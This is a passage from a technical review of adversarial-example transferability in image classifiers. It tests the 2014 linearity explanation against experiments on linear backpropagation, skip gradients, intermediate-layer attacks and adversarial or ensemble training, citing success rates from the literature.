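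In a second example, Nakkiran made a network vulnerable through excess nonlinearity. The images are entirely black or entirely white apart from slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a linear classifier can withstand any perturbation with an epsilon up to 0.9. When a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, its predictions changed on almost every test image at an epsilon of 0.01. The same network had been robust after one pass through the training data. This resembles Tanay and Griffin's account of overfitting and is the opposite of the 2014 diagnosis, because the network would have been more robust if it had stayed closer to linear.

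Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the construction and asked how often ordinary attacks produce perturbations of this kind. They used only a 100-step iterative attack, so their results do not show how one-step and iterative attacks compare. For each perturbation that fooled a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they measured how much it changed the average output of four other ResNet-50s with different starting weights. They divided this change by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes, so a value near zero means that the perturbation hardly changed the other networks' average output.

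The share of successful perturbations with a value below 0.1 was 39.6% at an epsilon of 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Perturbations specific to one network are therefore common when epsilon is small, but rare at the sizes that most transfer experiments use. Weakly aligned linear models would show a similar trend, since small perturbations transfer badly between them.

Two other findings by Crawford and colleagues are harder to explain with linear models. They perturbed images at an epsilon of 16/255, then applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used to train the network. After these changes, 95.1% of images with ordinary perturbations kept the attacker's class, compared with only 3.9% of images with constructed perturbations. Of the images with constructed perturbations, 85.7% returned to the correct class. Crawford and colleagues also plotted the loss for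 the attacker's class around several perturbed images. The loss curved about as gently around perturbations that affected the other networks as it did around unmodified images. It had a sharp minimum around perturbations that did not affect the other networks, so a small random change was enough to undo the attack.

A two-class linear model cannot have such a minimum, because along any straight line its loss only rises, only falls or stays constant. These perturbations seem to end in small pockets, like the hole that Liu and colleagues found near one photograph. That would explain why the perturbations fail to transfer.

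## Experiments that make the source model more linear

If adversarial perturbations transfer because networks share a linear part, they should transfer better when the source model is more linear. The nonlinear part differs between networks, so a perturbation computed without it would use less of its limited size on details specific to the source. Researchers have tested this prediction by removing nonlinear units from the source model, or by keeping them but ignoring them when computing the gradient.

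The prediction that a more linear source improves transfer cannot hold all the way to a fully linear model, because the perturbations that Charles and colleagues computed on linear SVMs barely transferred to neural networks. At best, transfer improves up to some intermediate degree of linearity and then declines.

### Removing ReLUs from a VGG-19

Guo and colleagues took a VGG-19 that classified 93.34% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and removed every ReLU from its last two blocks, which they describe as making that part of the network purely linear. They attacked the altered network at an epsilon of 0.03 and tested the perturbations on the original VGG-19 and three other networks. Results on those three were similar, so the table includes only one of them, the wide ResNet.

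| Source | One-step, original VGG-19 | One-step, wide ResNet | Iterative, original VGG-19 | Iterative, wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-19 | 66.7% | 39.5% | 100.0% | 64.3% |
| ReLUs removed, no retraining | 45.0% | 28.7% | 90.9% | 76.7% |
| ReLUs removed, best point in retraining | 82.3% | 55.4% | 99.7% | 91.4% |

Removing ReLUs from the VGG-19 without retraining it made the iterative attack worse at fooling the original VGG-19 but better at fooling the wide ResNet. The linearity explanation predicts this if the removed ReLUs mostly contributed details specific to the VGG-19. The one-step attack became worse against both networks. Guo and colleagues point out that removing ReLUs makes the source less accurate, and that an inaccurate source has gradients unlike those of the targets. That could explain the one-step result, but not why the iterative attack, using the same source,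 became better at fooling the wide ResNet.

The gap between the two attacks on the wide ResNet also grew, from 25 points to 48. A two-class linear source would produce no gap, so the altered VGG-19 is still far from a linear function of the pixels, presumably because its earlier blocks keep their ReLUs. The experiment linearized how the network uses the features those blocks compute. Its success supports the idea that networks use similar features in a roughly linear way, which is weaker than the claim that they resemble a linear classifier on the pixels.

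Retraining the altered network for even one epoch made both attacks transfer better than they did from the original VGG-19. Transfer peaked after about 80 epochs, just after a cut in the learning rate, and then declined, which Guo and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The final network still transferred better than the original, and so did a network trained from scratch without the ReLUs. Guo and colleagues give the peak figures for reference only; they are somewhat optimistic, because finding the best epoch requires testing on the target models.

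Guo and colleagues concluded from these results that the 2014 hypothesis was "partially verified". The caution is justified because the experiment could not change linearity alone. Removing ReLUs changes accuracy, retraining restores it, and both steps affect transfer. In one variant, they froze the earlier blocks and retrained only the linear ones. Transfer improved at first but ended below that of the original VGG-19. They attribute this to the reduced capacity to learn, which is plausible, but the result shows that a more linear source can also transfer worse.

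The experiment also changed only the source model, while the 2014 explanation applies to the targets as well. An experimenter could remove ReLUs from the targets, retrain them to their old accuracy and attack them from an ordinary source. If a shared linear part causes transfer, attacks transferred from the source should fool these targets more often than they fool the originals, at least if the new targets are no easier to fool with attacks computed on the targets themselves.

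### Linear backpropagation

To avoid the loss of accuracy, Guo and colleagues left the ReLUs in place when the network computes its scores and ignored them only when computing the gradient. They call this linear backpropagation, or LinBP. For a network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_d$, the ordinary loss gradient is

$$\nabla_x J = W_1 D_1 W_2 D_2 \cdots W_{d-1} D_{d-1} W_d\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial f}$$

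where $f$ is the vector of scores and $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit in layer $i$ that is switched on and a 0 for each that is off. Linear backpropagation drops these matrices from layer $k$ onwards:

$$\tilde\nabla_x J = W_1 D_1 \cdots W_{k-1} D_{k-1}\, W_k W_{k+1} \cdots W_d\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial f}$$

In an invented example, a network has two inputs and two ReLU units. The first unit receives $x_1 + x_2$ and the second receives $x_1 - 2x_2$. The correct class's lead is the first unit's output plus twice the second's. At the input $(0.5, 0.5)$, the units receive 1 and −0.5, so only the first is on and the lead is 1. The ordinary gradient of the lead is $(1, 1)$ because only the first unit contributes. Linear backpropagation also includes the second unit and gives $(1,1) + 2\,(1,-2) = (3,-3)$. With an epsilon of 0.1, an attacker who wants to lower the lead moves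 to $(0.4, 0.4)$ using the ordinary gradient and to $(0.4, 0.6)$ using the linear one.

On the source, the ordinary step lowers the lead to 0.8 and the linear step leaves it at 1. Now suppose a target has the same weights, but a constant of 1 added to the second unit's input keeps that unit on. The target's lead at the original input is 2. The ordinary step leaves it at 2, while the linear step lowers it to 1.4. Linear backpropagation can thus help when the source and target have similar weights but different units switched on, though at least in this example it is less accurate about the source.

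On CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.03, linear backpropagation raised the iterative attack's average success on five target networks from 51.5% to 78.4%. Against the wide ResNet it reached 91.6% without any retraining, about the same as the best retrained network. With a ResNet-50 as the source on ImageNet, it raised the average from 22.2% to 46.2% at an epsilon of 0.03 and from 38.6% to 75.5% at 0.05.

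The one-step attack gained much less on ImageNet, going from 26.2% to 28.6% at 0.03 and from 36.1% to 39.5% at 0.05. This counts against the simplest version of the linearity explanation. If the linear gradient were much closer than the ordinary one to the targets' gradients at the original photograph, a single step along it should already transfer much better. Most of the gain in the multi-step attack must therefore build up over many steps. The linear gradient may change sign less often, so that pixels move further and details specific to the source cancel out. Comparing the 2-norms of the two kinds of perturbation would show how much of the gain comes from their size.

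Targeted attacks are a stricter test of the shared linear classifier claim. At an epsilon of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, linear backpropagation raised the average targeted success rate from 63.9% to 90.4%. On ImageNet, the rate rose only from 0.2% to 6.7% with a ResNet-50 as the source, and from 0.1% to 0.3% with an Inception v3. Targeted success on the Inception v3 itself fell from almost 100% to 4.3%. The linear gradient is evidently a poor guide to how that network tells 1,000 classes apart, even though linear backpropagation doubled the success of untargeted attacks from it.

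### Better gradients on the source

A rival explanation is that ignoring ReLUs gives the attacker a more useful gradient, regardless of what the networks have in common. If so, the attack should also improve against the source model, and it often does. Linear backpropagation raised the one-step attack's success rate on its source model, VGG-19, from 66.7% to 92.5%. Guo and colleagues compare the method with a known attack on models that have misleading gradients, which replaces a problematic layer with a smoother one during the backward pass. *Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also proposed changing the derivative of the ReLU, but it did so to improve attacks on the source model and did not appeal to linearity.

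Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, analysed a two-layer ReLU network with independent, normally distributed weights. They assumed that the attacker is looking for a particular input $x^\star$ and minimises half the squared distance between the network's outputs at $x$ and at $x^\star$. Averaged over the random weights, the ordinary gradient is

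$$\frac{N}{2}(x - x^\star) + \frac{N}{2\pi}\left(\Theta\, x^\star - \frac{\|x^\star\|}{\|x\|}\sin\Theta\; x\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of hidden units and $\Theta$ the angle between $x$ and $x^\star$. The average linear gradient is just the first term, so a step against it goes straight towards $x^\star$. From this they proved that, with small enough steps, linear backpropagation ends on average at least as close to $x^\star$ as the ordinary method after any given number of steps.

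If $x$ and $x^\star$ are perpendicular and equally long, the average ordinary gradient points only about 9° away from the right direction, though it is 40% shorter. Linear backpropagation kept its advantage in simulations that gave both gradients the same length, so length does not fully explain the advantage. It also did better in attacks on trained CIFAR-10 networks. After five steps, the iterative attack fooled a VGG-16 on 71.4% of images with ordinary gradients and 97.8% with linear ones. After 500 steps, both succeeded on every image.

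The theorem concerns how fast an attack on one network converges, so it does not show that the resulting adversarial example will fool another network. Faster convergence also probably does not explain the main transfer results, because Guo and colleagues ran the ordinary attack until more steps no longer helped. The linear gradient must have led the attack to a different endpoint that other networks were more sensitive to.

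### Gradients that ReLUs and pooling cut off

Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, argue that the problem is gradient truncation in ReLU and max-pooling layers. A ReLU that is off passes back no gradient. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch and passes the gradient back to that value alone, so three of the four entries in a two-by-two patch receive none. On this account, linear backpropagation works because it restores information that these layers cut off.

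They first set random entries of the gradient to zero inside a ResNet-50, which made transfer worse. This is weak support, because random damage to the gradient should harm an attack under almost any explanation. They then replaced some of the zeros in the ReLU derivatives with ones. As both accounts predict, transfer improved steadily as they replaced more zeros and was best when they replaced all of them, which is linear backpropagation.

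Max-pooling provides a better test. Replacing all the zeros in its backward pass treats the layer as a sum, which is linear. Transfer was best when the experimenters replaced about 30% of the zeros. It declined when they replaced more, though it stayed above that of the ordinary attack. A fully linear backward pass was therefore not the best choice for this layer.

Wang, Tong and He's own method uses smooth but nonlinear derivatives. For a ReLU whose input is $z$, it uses

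$$\sigma(z)\,\big(1 + z\,(1-\sigma(z))\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

which is the derivative of a smooth relative of the ReLU called SiLU. For the inactive unit in the earlier example, with an input of −0.5, this gives 0.26, between the 0 of the ordinary gradient and the 1 of the linear one. For max-pooling, the method shares the gradient among all the values in the patch and gives larger values more. The table shows averages over nine ImageNet targets, three of them adversarially trained, for a ten-step attack on a ResNet-50 at an epsilon of 8/255.

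| Backward pass | Average success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.6% |
| Linear backpropagation | 29.3% |
| Smooth derivative for ReLUs only | 31.0% |
| Smooth derivative for max-pooling only | 21.7% |
| Both smooth derivatives | 37.1% |

The full method beats linear backpropagation by 8 points, but most of that lead comes from max-pooling, which linear backpropagation doesn't change. For ReLUs, the smooth derivative is less than 2 points better than the linear one in this test, and about 4 points better when the attack also uses momentum, a running average of past gradients. The results show that an attacker can get the same benefit without linearity, so the success of linear backpropagation is not specific evidence that networks are linear. They don't show that linearity is harmful.

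Another comparison in the same work suggests that linear backpropagation may help by smoothing the source's gradient. Some attacks correct each gradient using others sampled at nearby points. When Wang, Tong and He used 20 such samples per step, the ordinary gradient reached an average of 41.2% and linear backpropagation 45.2%, so the advantage of linear backpropagation shrank from 12 points to 4. If sampling and linear backpropagation remove much the same thing, it is probably the short-range detail in the source's gradient. The structure that the networks share could be linear or gently curved.

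### Skip connections

In a ResNet, each block adds the output of a few layers, called the residual module, to an unchanged copy of its own input. The path that carries the copy is the skip connection. If $z_i$ is the input to a block and $f_{i+1}$ its residual module, then

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i)$$

and the gradient gains a factor of $1 + \partial f_{i+1}/\partial z_i$ at each block. The 1 comes from the skip connection, which is exactly linear. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, proposed the skip gradient method, which multiplies the other term by a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With two blocks whose residual derivatives are both 0.5, the ordinary factor is $1.5^2 = 2.25$, and the path through both skip connections contributes 1, or 44% of it. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, the factor falls to $1.1^2 = 1.21$ and that path contributes 83%.

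In their first experiment, they attacked a ResNet-18 at an epsilon of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale and tested the perturbations on a VGG-19. Success rose from 52.5% to 62.1% when the gradient bypassed the last two residual modules. With a ResNet-152 as the source and $\gamma = 0.2$, the ten-step attack's average success on six other networks rose from 32% to 62%. The one-step attack, for which they used a milder $\gamma$ of 0.5, rose only from 29% to 33%. Linear backpropagation showed the same pattern on ImageNet. In Guo and colleagues' retest with a ResNet-50, the skip gradient method helped the iterative attack but made the one-step attack slightly worse.

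One can read this as support for linearity, since the method favours a linear path over a nonlinear one. Wu and colleagues instead attribute the transfer to skip connections preserving low-level information, such as simple visual patterns, which they think different networks share. The effect of $\gamma$ gives some reason to prefer their explanation. On DenseNets, which have many more skip connections, transfer was best at a $\gamma$ of about 0.5 and declined when the residual modules were given less weight. They suggest that the attack then lost too much information about the classes. The method also usually strengthened the one-step attack against the source itself, so better gradients may again explain part of the gain.

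Linear backpropagation and the skip gradient method interact, which complicates the linear reading. Removing the ReLUs from a residual module's backward pass makes the gradient through that module larger, so a smaller share of the gradient comes through the skip connection. Guo and colleagues therefore had to scale the module's gradient back to its ordinary size when they applied linear backpropagation to ResNets. Adding the skip gradient method, with $\gamma = 0.5$, raised the average attack success rate on ImageNet from 46.2% to 52.0% at an epsilon of 0.03, so each method seems to contribute something the other does not.

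### A linear map in place of the later layers

Intermediate-layer attacks go further and discard the source's later layers altogether. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression*, first ran an ordinary iterative attack on a photograph. At each step they recorded the loss and the features, meaning the outputs of a chosen middle layer. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the loss from the change in the features. Its weights $w^*$ replace all the later layers, and a second attack looks for the perturbation $\eta$ within epsilon that maximises

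$$\big(g(x+\eta) - g(x)\big)\cdot w^*$$

where $g$ computes the features. With a ResNet-50 as the source and an epsilon of 16/255, this raised average success on ten ImageNet networks from 48.4% to 88.6%. At 8/255, the figure rose from 27.5% to 63.4%.

They offer two explanations. First, the replacement for the later layers is linear, which may help transfer for the reason Guo and colleagues gave in 2020. Second, the weights are approximately a sum of many feature changes from the first attack, each multiplied by the loss at that step. This sum may point in a more damaging direction than any single change.

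An older attack of this kind helps to judge the first explanation. It pushes the features further in the direction of the total change that the first attack produced, without using regression. It reached 87.5% at 16/255 and 60.0% at 8/255, so fitting the loss added only 1 to 3 points. But the older objective is also linear in the features, so its success doesn't rule out a benefit from linearity.

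A further experiment suggests that much of the benefit comes from the size of the feature change. Normalising that size, so that the attack gained nothing from making the change larger, cut average success from 88.6% to 31.5% at 16/255, well below the ordinary attack's 48.4%. The normalised attack was also slightly below the ordinary attack at 8/255, and remained above it only at 4/255, by about 3 points. The direction that the regression finds therefore does not account for the benefit by itself. The test is imperfect, because dividing by the size of the change makes the objective nonlinear too. But a large disturbance to features that several networks compute would transfer whether or not the later layers were close to linear.

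### Retests and transformers

Other researchers have confirmed that linear backpropagation improves transfer between convolutional networks. Wang, Tong and He found that it improved transfer for all five attacks they combined it with. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) tested it with a ResNet-50 as the source. Combined with momentum and random changes to the input, it fooled three other networks on 89% to 99.5% of images, but targeted attacks succeeded on only 3% to 26%. On targeted attacks, the paper's own method beat the best combination that included linear backpropagation by an average of 33.5 percentage points.

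Transformers are a harder case for the linear account because their attention step multiplies computed values together, and this operation has no obvious linear substitute. Wang, Tong and He warn that their method may not apply directly to transformers, since it changes ReLUs and max-pooling.

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) benchmarks more than 30 methods, including linear backpropagation, the skip gradient method and the regression attack. It uses five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and one network built from fully connected layers, each as both source and target. The paper reports that methods that change the gradient computation generally transfer better from transformers than from traditional convolutional networks. The benchmark isn't fully independent, because it shares three authors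 with the 2020 paper on linear backpropagation.

In the same benchmark, attacks also transferred better with changes that don't make the source model more linear. An ordinary iterative attack on a ResNet-50 at an epsilon of 8/255 left the target models with an average accuracy of 87.8%. The best combination of noise, random changes to the image and momentum left them with an average of 42.4% across all the sources. The difference is only a rough guide to the improvement, because the first average covers one source and the second covers all of them.

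Results for the regression attack vary widely between transformers. According to *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023), the attack averaged only 13.2% on twelve other models at 8/255 when the source was a Swin transformer, even with the best choice of layer. The 63.4% from a ResNet-50 at the same epsilon was measured only on convolutional networks, so some of the gap is due to the different targets. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the 2026 benchmark, includes four transformer-based targets and concludes that changing the source's backward pass consistently improves transfer, which it attributes to more effective gradients. For transformer sources, it recommends changing how the gradient passes through attention and between image patches. This makes the gradients more diverse but has no clear connection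 with linearity.

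## Comparisons across architectures and training methods

The linearity explanation predicts high transfer between ordinary networks trained on the same data, because they should all resemble the same linear classifier. Transfer should fall if one model is much less linear, or if its training leads it to rely on different directions. Comparing different kinds of model is a less controlled test than altering one network's gradients, because the models usually differ in several ways at once. But these comparisons also vary the target models, which the experiments with more linear source models kept fixed.

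### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks in 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST with different random seeds, which determined the starting weights, the training batches, and the units that dropout switched off during training. One-step perturbations with an epsilon of 0.25, computed on the whole ensemble, gave it an error rate of 91.1%. Perturbations computed on only one member still gave the ensemble an error rate of 87.9%. If the ensemble averages its members' probabilities, the attacked network contributes only a twelfth of the output, so these perturbations must have caused errors in most of the other networks too.

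The result is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples come from quirks of individual networks, because averaging would remove those quirks. It also confirms that adversarial examples often transfer between ordinary networks, at least at this large epsilon. But the twelve networks shared an architecture and a task, and networks this similar could make the same mistakes whether or not they were linear.

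Changing the training method made a much bigger difference. Goodfellow and colleagues adversarially trained a maxout network on one-step examples, which cut its error rate under a direct one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Perturbations computed on the new network gave the ordinary one an error rate of only 40.9%. The ordinary network was as easy to fool as before, so the new network's perturbations must have pointed in less damaging directions, which fits the prediction. Training on random noise of the same size barely lowered the error rate under attack, to 86.2%. This also fits, because random noise is nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

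In the other direction, perturbations from the ordinary network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from attacking it directly. This was less expected, because on a two-class linear model no perturbation within epsilon can do more damage than the direct one-step attack. The gap is only 1.7 points, and the two-class result need not hold for MNIST's ten classes, but later work found a much larger gap of the same kind on ImageNet.

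### Less linear model families

The RBF network, a deliberately nonlinear model from 2014, had an average confidence of 1.2% in its mistakes under a direct one-step attack, compared with 60.6% on unmodified digits. Its confidence falls exponentially with the squared distance from a stored point. If these averages are typical, the attack made the squared distance about nine times as large, since $\ln 0.012$ is about nine times $\ln 0.606$, and the perturbed digits were about three times as far from the nearest stored point.

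A system that rejected low-confidence answers would catch most of these mistakes and would also handle pure noise well. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave the models random images, the maxout network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit in 98.35% of cases and the linear softmax classifier in 59.8%, but the RBF network never did. As the agreement test showed, transferred perturbations also fooled the RBF network less than half as often as they fooled the softmax classifier. However, the RBF network was shallow and much less capable than the maxout network, so linearity was not the only difference between them.

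*Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2017) compares models that differ in nonlinearity but are about equally accurate. A dense associative memory stores a set of patterns and classifies an image by how strongly it overlaps with each of them. It applies the function $F_n(x) = x^n$, which is zero for negative $x$, to each overlap. The model's answer depends on differences in $F_n$, so its response to a small change is roughly proportional to the derivative, $n x^{n-1}$. With $n = 2$, this derivative is a ReLU, apart from a constant factor. With $n = 30$, a pattern with an overlap of 0.9 contributes only about 5% as much to the response as one with an overlap of 1 ($0.9^{29} \approx 0.05$). As $n$ increases, the models shift from combining many partial features to comparing the image with a few whole prototypes.

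Models with $n$ equal to 2, 3, 20 and 30, all trained on MNIST, misclassified between 1.4% and 1.8% of the test digits. Each adversarial example was a digit moved along the gradient until it was just past the source model's boundary. Examples from the models with $n = 2$ and $n = 3$ hardly transferred to the model with $n = 30$, which still classified about 97% of them correctly, but examples from the model with $n = 30$ did fool the models with a small $n$.

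Krotov and Hopfield say their explanation follows the same line of thought as the 2014 one, with some differences. The linearity explanation predicts their result, but the perturbations also differed in size. Suppose two linear classifiers have identical weights but different constants, so that one boundary is 1 unit from an image and the other is 3 units away. A perturbation that just crosses the nearer boundary never fools the other classifier, while one that just crosses the farther boundary fools both. This reproduces the one-way transfer even though both models are linear and have the same weights. The perturbations from the model with $n = 30$ were large, often making the image look like a mixture of two digits. A fairer test would lengthen the perturbations from the other models to match.

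Krotov and Hopfield also replaced the ReLUs in ordinary networks with higher powers. These networks resisted attacks better than before, but not as well as the associative memories. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) warns against assuming that any network with high-degree activations is robust, and stresses that changing $F$ changes the kind of computation the model performs. The models being compared therefore differ in what they learn as well as in how nonlinear they are.

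### Networks whose own gradients mislead

The 1.7-point anomaly in 2014 was an early sign of a flaw in one-step adversarial training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that this training can produce a network that looks robust only because its gradient at the original image points the wrong way.

Each update adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the point where a one-step attack on the network ends. Two very different networks can achieve a low loss there. One has a low loss everywhere within epsilon of the image, so it is truly robust. The other has a high loss at some points within epsilon, but its gradient does not lead the attack to them:

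$$J(x^{adv}_{\text{one-step}}, y) \ll \max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(x+\eta, y)$$

Training can reach this second outcome because the network's weights determine both the attack and the defence. Making the loss curve sharply within a tiny distance of each image is enough to redirect the gradient, and the loss need not change much elsewhere.

A one-pixel example shows how this affects transfer. Let $\delta$ be the change to the pixel in units of epsilon, and suppose the correct class leads by

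$$s(\delta) = 2 - 3\delta + 5\delta\,e^{-(\delta/0.02)^2}$$

The last term never changes the lead by more than 0.05, but it changes the slope at the original image from −3 in an ordinary network without the term to +2 in the bent network. The one-step attack is meant to lower the lead, but on the bent network it moves the pixel to $\delta = -1$, where the lead rises to 5 and both networks still give the right answer. On the ordinary network, the attack moves the pixel to $\delta = +1$, where both networks have a lead of −1 and give the wrong answer, so this perturbation transfers to the bent network.

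Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found this pattern in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step adversarial examples. They used a one-step attack that raises the probability of the least likely class, with an epsilon of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. The table gives raw error rates.

| Perturbation computed on | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
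|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| The same network | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 42.1% | 35.2% |
| The same network, after a random step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The direct attack added 4.6 points to the adversarially trained network's error rate, while perturbations from Inception v4 added 14.3. The same perturbations added 21.8 points to the ordinary network's error rate, so adversarial training weakened transfer, but far less than one would infer from the direct attack alone. Perturbations from the adversarially trained network transferred less well, giving an ordinary Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3.

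Two other measurements confirm that adversarial training made the network less linear. The paper's approximation ratio appears to mean that the one-step attack achieved 19% of the iterative attack's loss on the ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average cosine between the one-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. On a two-class linear model, the ratio would be 100% and the cosine would be 1, so even the ordinary network was far from linear by these measures. The adversarially trained network had a longer gradient than the ordinary one, so the attack did not fail because the loss was flat.

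On three convolutional networks trained on MNIST, the one-step attack achieved 17% to 25% of the iterative attack's loss before adversarial training and 0% to 8% after it. On a fully connected network, adversarial training reduced the figure from 49% to 16%. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues judged this network to be very close to linear and thought its near-linearity made it less prone to the flaw.

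The last row of the table is also evidence about ordinary networks. The attacker first moves every pixel by half of epsilon in a random direction, then computes the gradient at the new point and uses it to choose the direction of a second move of the same size. If the scores were linear, about half the pixels would end up moved by epsilon in the harmful direction and the rest would return to where they started, so the perturbation would have only half its usual effect. Instead, it fooled all three ordinary networks more often than usual. The gradient a short distance from the image must be a much better guide than the gradient at the image itself.

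However, the random step made the perturbations transfer less well. One would expect this if other networks do not share the bends near each image, because the random step then uses up half of epsilon without improving the direction.

The adversarially trained Inception v3 is sharply nonlinear close to each image, but perturbations from other networks still fool it. Transfer depends on the target network's average slope along the perturbation, which hardly changes when the bends cover only a small part of the path. A network that is nonlinear near an image can therefore still be nearly linear over longer distances and vulnerable to transferred perturbations. Local linearity matters more in the source network, at least for one-step attacks, because the attacker relies on the gradient at the original image.

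The claim about broad directions needs a similar correction because it relies on the loss gradient, which can be misleading. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues searched for mutually perpendicular directions that were aligned with the gradient and fooled the network. For the ordinary Inception v3, they found more than 50 such directions for 30% of images. For the adversarially trained version, at an epsilon of 10 or more, they found no such directions for about 80% of images and at least 90 for most of the rest. The transferred attacks showed that harmful directions still existed for the 80%, but the gradient no longer pointed towards them.

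"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" proposes adding perturbations computed on other networks with fixed weights, so that the network being trained cannot weaken them by curving its own loss surface. The paper tests the trained networks against attacks computed on several architectures that supplied no training perturbations, and reports the highest error rate from any of 20 transferred attacks.

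| Training | Inception v3 | Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.2% | 44.4% |
| One-step adversarial | 40.8% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 34.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training raised the error rate on unmodified photographs only slightly, to 23.6% and 20.2%. Learning to resist perturbations from a few networks also protected against perturbations from others. This supports the idea that ordinary networks share harmful directions, whether or not these come from a linear classifier. The trained networks were still vulnerable to direct iterative attacks, so the training had not removed the harmful directions specific to them.

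### Slightly robust source models

Adversarial training can also make a network a much better source of transferable perturbations. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) attacked ResNet-50s adversarially trained with perturbations of different sizes. The training used iterative attacks, which are much harder to evade by curving the loss surface near an image. All the networks had the same architecture and were trained on ImageNet, so differences between them as sources should come from the training method.

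The researchers perturbed 1,000 photographs towards randomly chosen classes, with an epsilon of 16/255 and 300 steps, and counted how often other networks assigned the images to the chosen class. The table shows results for their strongest loss function. The first column of results is an average over eight convolutional networks. ViT is a vision transformer, and CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with text.

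| Source's training perturbations (2-norm) | Convolutional networks | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Up to 0.1 | 72.6% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Up to 1 | 57.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The adversarial training needed only tiny perturbations. On a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation with a 2-norm of 0.1 typically changes each value by less than a tenth of a level on the 0 to 255 scale. The attack could change each value by up to 16 levels.

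Part of the explanation may be that adversarial training makes the source more linear. Qin and colleagues, among others, had found that iterative adversarial training makes the loss curve less, and with a smoother source, less of the perturbation should depend on details specific to that model. However, transfer to convolutional networks peaked when the training perturbations had a 2-norm of about 0.1 and then fell, whereas transfer to ViT and CLIP was better at 1. When the targets were adversarially trained, more robust sources worked better. The best source therefore depends on the target, so no property of the source alone, including its linearity, can explain all the results.

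Springer and colleagues suggest instead that the networks must share features. On their account, a slightly robust network relies on features that all ordinary networks use to some extent. A very robust one does not use the fragile features that ordinary networks also depend on, so perturbations crafted against it leave those features unchanged.

To test this, they perturbed photographs so that the output of the source network's second-to-last layer matched its output for an unrelated target photograph. They then measured the cosine between the outputs for the perturbed and target photographs at the same layer of another network. On VGG-16, the average cosine was 0.33 for the ordinary source, 0.53 for the source trained at 0.1, and 0.33 for the source trained at 5. On ViT, the averages were 0.07, 0.20 and 0.09. The rise and fall matches that of the targeted attacks fairly well. The absolute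 values are harder to interpret because the study gives no cosines for unrelated photographs without a perturbation.

Springer and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks, even convolutional ones, may not share many features. If so, untargeted attacks could transfer between them at high rates because of a small overlap in features or a few very vulnerable features. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the networks closely resemble one linear classifier, though they could still resemble one weakly. However, the test covers only the second-to-last layer, and networks can respond similarly to an image while representing it differently.

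### Accurate networks trained to be fooled separately

If the data and the architecture forced networks to share their weaknesses, no training method could separate them without losing accuracy. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's in the box?!'*, trained sets of three to eight ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 so that perturbations would not transfer within a set. All the networks had the same architecture and training images. A penalty discouraged each network's loss from rising when an image moved along another network's gradient:

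$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} \max\big(J_i(x + \epsilon_1 \nabla_x J_j,\, y) - J_i(x,y),\; 0\big)$$

A similar penalty used an approximation to the signs of the gradient, and a third term pushed the gradients of different networks apart.

With three networks, accuracy on unmodified images was 94.1%, the same as for an ordinary network. An iterative attack with an epsilon of 0.031 fooled the network it was computed on almost every time, but the other two networks classified the perturbed images with 96.2% accuracy. Networks can therefore learn the task accurately without sharing adversarial examples, even when they have the same architecture and data. Nakkiran built perturbations specifically not to transfer, whereas these came from ordinary attacks and rarely transferred because the training had changed the networks.

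The 96.2% accuracy is higher than the accuracy on unmodified images, which suggests that the perturbations helped the other networks. The attack uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation contains information about that label. A network trained on such perturbations may learn to use that information, an effect that Kurakin and colleagues had called label leaking. Part of the apparent resistance could come from this effect instead of from unrelated weaknesses. Attacks not used in training were somewhat more successful. Accuracy under one such attack, designed to produce highly confident mistakes, was 89.5% with three networks and 79.1% with eight.

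The networks still shared some adversarial examples. In a set of four, perturbations computed on three networks left the fourth about 97% accurate, but perturbations computed on all four together reduced every network's accuracy to about zero. As in Charles and colleagues' theorem for linear classifiers, an attack on a single model can miss a fooling direction that the models share.

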